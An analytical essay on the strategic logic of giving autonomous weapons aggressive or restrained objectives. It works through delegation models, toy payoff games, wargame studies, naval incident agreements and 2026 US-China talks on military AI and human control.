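The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat works better when the side making it can't easily back out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he noted that a government can make a threat more believable by openly giving authority to a commander known to be eager to carry it out. He also imagined a "little black box" that would respond to an attack automatically. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, explains that the more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing the other side's nerve. But the box would also start a war whenever the wrong combination of events set it off.

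Economists call a related idea strategic delegation. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) showed that a firm's owner can earn more profit by telling the manager to pursue something other than profit, because rivals respond to the manager's goal.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 12 minus their combined output, and production costs nothing. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If one owner gives his manager a bonus of 3 for every unit sold, that manager produces 6, the rival cuts its output to 3, and the first firm earns 18 before the manager's pay while the rival earns 9. But if both owners offer bonuses, each choosing the best response to the other's, each firm produces 4.8 and earns only about 11.5.

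The bonus is profitable because the rival responds by producing less. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices instead, owners prefer managers who are less keen to sell, because a rival answers a price cut with one of its own. By the same reasoning, an aggressive agent helps a state only against an opponent that will give way.

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) applies this kind of reasoning to national leaders. It defines a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country has at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the whole country would. The bias is above 1 for a leader who keeps much of the plunder or becomes famous by winning, and may be below 1 for one who expects to lose office after a defeat.

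In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning. War costs each side 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. The average gain from winning is 20 and the average loss, including the cost of the war, is 30. A leader with bias B therefore values war at

20B − 30,

and attacks if his bias is above 1.5. He will accept a payment instead if it is at least 20 − 30/B. An unbiased leader on the other side will pay up to 10, which is what his country would lose on average by fighting.

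| Leader's bias | Smallest payment he will accept | Outcome against an unbiased leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none needed | Peace, no payment |
| 2 | 5 | Peace, payment of 5 |
| 3 | 10 | Peace, payment of 10 |
| 4 | 12.5 | War |

Citizens who would never choose this war can gain from a leader who would choose it, as long as his bias is at most 3. But if both countries choose leaders with a bias of 3, they go to war and each loses 10 on average. This gain also depends entirely on the other side making concessions. Jackson and Morelli show that when countries can't make payments to avoid war, citizens do best with an unbiased leader.

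Uncertainty makes an aggressive choice more dangerous. Suppose the winner's prize is either 40 or 60, and the country doesn't know which when it chooses its leader. A leader with a bias of 2 gets 5 in the first case and 10 in the second. A leader with a bias of 3 gets 10 in the first case but goes to war in the second. If the country is 90 per cent sure that the prize is 40, the more biased leader brings in 8 on average and the other 5.5, so it chooses the more biased one and accepts a 10 per cent chance of war. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time and concludes that a country able to select its leader will always select one biased towards war.

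### A game between two states

The same problem arises when states choose objectives for their weapons. Suppose each state picks a restrained or an aggressive objective before a crisis, and these are its results:

| | Other state restrained | Other state aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrained** | 3 | 1 |
| **Aggressive** | 4 | 0 |

A state does better by one point if it is aggressive towards a restrained opponent, because the opponent gives way. If the opponent is aggressive, restraint is better by one point, because giving way is less damaging than a clash. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, each with one aggressive state and one restrained state, but it does not determine which state is aggressive.

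Suppose neither state knows what the other will pick, and let x be the probability that the other is aggressive. Restraint then gives 3 − 2x on average, and aggression gives 4(1 − x). These are equal when x is one half, so in the mixed equilibrium each state picks aggression half the time, and both do so in a quarter of crises. Each state averages 2, although both would get 3 if they were always restrained.

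A more destructive clash makes aggression rarer. If a clash costs each side d instead of giving it 0, the probability of choosing aggression falls to

x = 1/(2 + d).

| Result of a clash for each state | Chance that each is aggressive | Share of crises in which both are | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| −2 | 25% | 6% | 2.5 |
| −8 | 10% | 1% | 2.8 |

This is a version of the argument that terrifying weapons prevent war. It assumes that whoever picks the objective takes into account all the harm a clash would do. A weapons programme that picks its objective by counting simulated wins ignores that harm, so it would act as if d were zero, however bad the real war would be.

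### What the opponent has to know

The aggressive state gets 4 only if its opponent yields, and an opponent that doesn't know what it is facing has no reason to yield. Let v be the probability that a restrained opponent learns of the aggressive objective, believes it and has time to act on it. Suppose that otherwise the opponent stands its ground, the two clash and each gets 0. Aggression against a restrained opponent then has an expected result of 4v, which is better than the 3 from restraint only if v is above 75 per cent. If each of the three conditions has an independent 90 per cent chance of being met, v is 73 per cent, and restraint is the better choice whatever the other state does.

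The exact figure depends on the invented payoffs, but the premises are hard to satisfy for any learned weapon. An opponent can study a leader's character for years, but it can't see a weapon's reward function and may encounter the weapon too rarely to infer the objective from its behaviour. A state also has a reason to claim that its machines are more aggressive than they are, which makes honest claims less believable.

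A secret aggressive objective is as likely as a public one to cause a clash, but it deters nobody. Moscow kept its Perimetr system secret in the 1980s, though its purpose was to ensure nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the Soviet leadership. Most accounts say that officers in a bunker would have made the final decision. One explanation for the secrecy is that the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation was assured. Secrecy made sense if that was its main purpose, but an aggressive objective for a border patrol does not calm the state that chooses it.

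In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested what happens when players know little about an opponent's AI. The center's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players faced a nuclear-armed rival whose moves the organisers had scripted. One group knew how advanced the rival's AI was, while the other knew that the rival used AI but not how much it relied on it.

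In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, graded from 1 to 6 by how much pressure they put on the rival. Players who didn't know the rival's AI capability chose level 3 responses 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for players who did. CSIS interprets these responses as probes of the rival's abilities and resolve. The average level of pressure did not differ significantly between the groups. By the third round, the rival had attacked on a large scale, and the players who didn't know its AI capability chose a significantly stronger conventional response.

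These results suggest that hiding an objective can provoke a rival into testing it. But the sample was only 29 people, and the players lacked information about capability in general, not about what the AI had learned to pursue. CSIS also takes the similar first-round averages as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the comparison can't show this because both groups faced a rival that used AI.

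The opponent must also believe that the objective will stay the same, which conflicts with most safety advice. If officers can quickly recall a weapon or change its rules, the opponent may hope they will do so before anyone gets hurt. Removing that control would make the threat more believable, but officers could no longer stop a mistaken attack. Johnson adds that an enemy or a third party could deceive an automatic system into responding. A government that keeps its ability to intervene loses some bargaining power, but a patrol weapon will probably encounter far more misunderstandings than deliberate challenges.

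Giving systems more autonomy can make a threat more believable, but their speed can also leave the opponent less time to yield. RAND's exploratory study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports a wargame in which players put their systems on different settings of autonomy to show resolve, much like Schelling's delegation to an eager commander. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation, though one game can't show how often this would happen.

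Finally, the opponent has to be safer if it yields. A pilot has little reason to turn back if the weapon fires on retreating aircraft. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a country can't make its aggressor keep a promise of peace. A payment of 8 prevents war, but a payment of 10 does not, because the larger payment strengthens the aggressor enough to make an attack worthwhile. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. If so, an aggressive machine may fail to stop when its opponent gives in.

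### When restraint invites probing

Visible restraint has its own risk, because an opponent that expects no response may keep testing how far it can go, much as troops in Kashmir test a new battalion.

Suppose the opponent gains 2 from an intrusion if nobody stops it and loses 10 if the defender fires. If the defender fires with probability r, the opponent gains on average by intruding when 2(1 − r) is greater than 10r, or when r is below about 17 per cent. A weapon that fires on one intruder in ten therefore won't deter the opponent, but it will still cause shootings. A patrol can make intruding pointless without firing if it escorts every intruder out before the intruder gains anything. The opponent is therefore most likely to probe a restrained force when that force has no reliable response short of shooting.

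Probing is also more attractive if the opponent can keep what it gains, such as a new bunker or a few hundred metres of ground, because it can then repeat a small step many times. It is more attractive too if the opponent knows the exact engagement threshold. For example, if the opponent knows that a weapon fires only when a contact is more than 90 per cent likely to be hostile, it can make its boats look 85 per cent likely.

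A government can reduce this risk by announcing the steps it will always take, such as warning, following and blocking, while keeping the threshold for firing secret. The CSIS games suggest that secrecy, too, may attract some probing. But an opponent testing for the threshold would meet the announced steps first each time, which gives both sides time to stop.

Probing doesn't show that a state should have chosen an aggressive objective. In the two-state game, restraint includes giving way to an aggressive opponent, so its payoff is only 1. Real forces can refuse to give way without shooting first. A weapon that fires only when someone attacks the ship it guards may protect that ship just as well as one that searches for nearby targets to attack.

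### How people respond to losing a machine

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the presence of a crew changes how a state responds to losing an aircraft.

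He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, which acted as American planning staffs. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. He randomly assigned four teams to a version in which the aircraft was a drone, and three to a version in which it was crewed and all four people aboard died.

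None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three teams that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, chance would have produced that split only one time in 35. Members of the drone teams joked about sending the other country a bill. An army colonel on another team said, "The gloves are off." Two of the teams that lost a crew also wanted to send forces into the other country to recover the bodies.

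The drone teams still worried about looking weak, and they proposed protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. They favoured more forceful responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than of a drone, even when the pilot survived, so deaths don't fully explain the difference.

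The games had no opposing team, so nobody could find out how the other country would have responded to the strikes. All the players were American, and the downed drone was an unarmed aircraft with a human operator on the ground. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a state would respond if an autonomous weapon fired on its forces. If the weapon killed people, their government would probably be about as angry as if a human had fired, but that is an inference.

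A muted response to losing a drone can help end a crisis, but it can also encourage the next one. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his wargames were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they thought retaliation was unlikely. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* describes a later talk on his book, in which he said that drones also make leaders more willing to start confrontations. He expects conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense.

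In the two-state game, sending machines instead of crews could leave both states worse off. Suppose this raises the result of a clash from 0 to 0.5 for each state. Each then chooses aggression two-thirds of the time instead of half, and both choose it in 44 per cent of crises instead of 25. Although each clash does less harm, the average result falls from 2 to about 1.7.

RAND's game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A possible reason, based on Lin-Greenberg's results, is that an opponent can expect a much stronger response if it kills a crew. A state that wants to show commitment could station people in the place it means to defend without changing their engagement threshold. This puts those people in danger, and if someone kills them by mistake, the crisis will be harder to contain.

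### What states could agree on

Two states that both want restraint could agree to it, but each would gain a point in the game by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. Suppose that after a proven breach, both go back to choosing aggression half the time. The cheat then loses a point on average in every later crisis. If it expects N more crises and the other side can prove the breach with probability m, cheating once is worthwhile only if

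mN < 1.

With five more crises to come, an agreement needs at least a 20 per cent chance of proving each breach.

An agreement on reward functions would be hard to verify. Inspectors could read a reward function, but they couldn't be sure that the weapon in the field had been trained on it, or that engineers wouldn't load a different policy after the inspection. A single aggressive manoeuvre wouldn't prove a breach, because a sensor fault might have caused it. Inspecting a weapon would also show the other side how to defeat it, or how far their forces could go without drawing fire.

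States can check each other's conduct more easily than the rewards behind it, because the other side is usually present when the conduct happens. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Ships shadowing the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and the two sides agreed on signals and met every year to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit the number or type of ships, and neither side had to find out what the other rewarded its captains for.

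Dangerous encounters seem to have become less common afterwards, although relations between the two governments were also improving. The agreement could not stop a confrontation that a government wanted. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for CNAS. Their ideas include rules for how such systems behave near each other, markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, and areas that autonomous systems may not enter. Engineers could build some of these rules into a separate program that blocks forbidden moves, so outsiders could see a breach regardless of the weapon's objective. Markings are more doubtful because, if Lin-Greenberg is right, a sign that nobody is aboard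 could make an opponent more willing to shoot.

Rules of conduct would be easier to negotiate between two navies than through the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which need consensus. But the United States and China have found even two-way talks on AI difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recounts that, at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. That November, however, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

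In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Both governments published similar wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), though Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement didn't specify a starting date, which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to disclose. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

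Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent then said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both sides keep to the agreement, "major" may not cover a single shot at a patrol boat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

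The incident channel could help more directly by letting a government say quickly that its weapon had malfunctioned. The other side could then treat the event as an accident instead of a sign of an aggressive objective. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

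It is also unclear whether the channel will cover weapons. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected it to handle software that breaks into the other country's computers, or accidents that cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff. If the channel covered military systems, units would also have to report their own machines' mistakes, and few would do so promptly if reporting damaged their commander's career.
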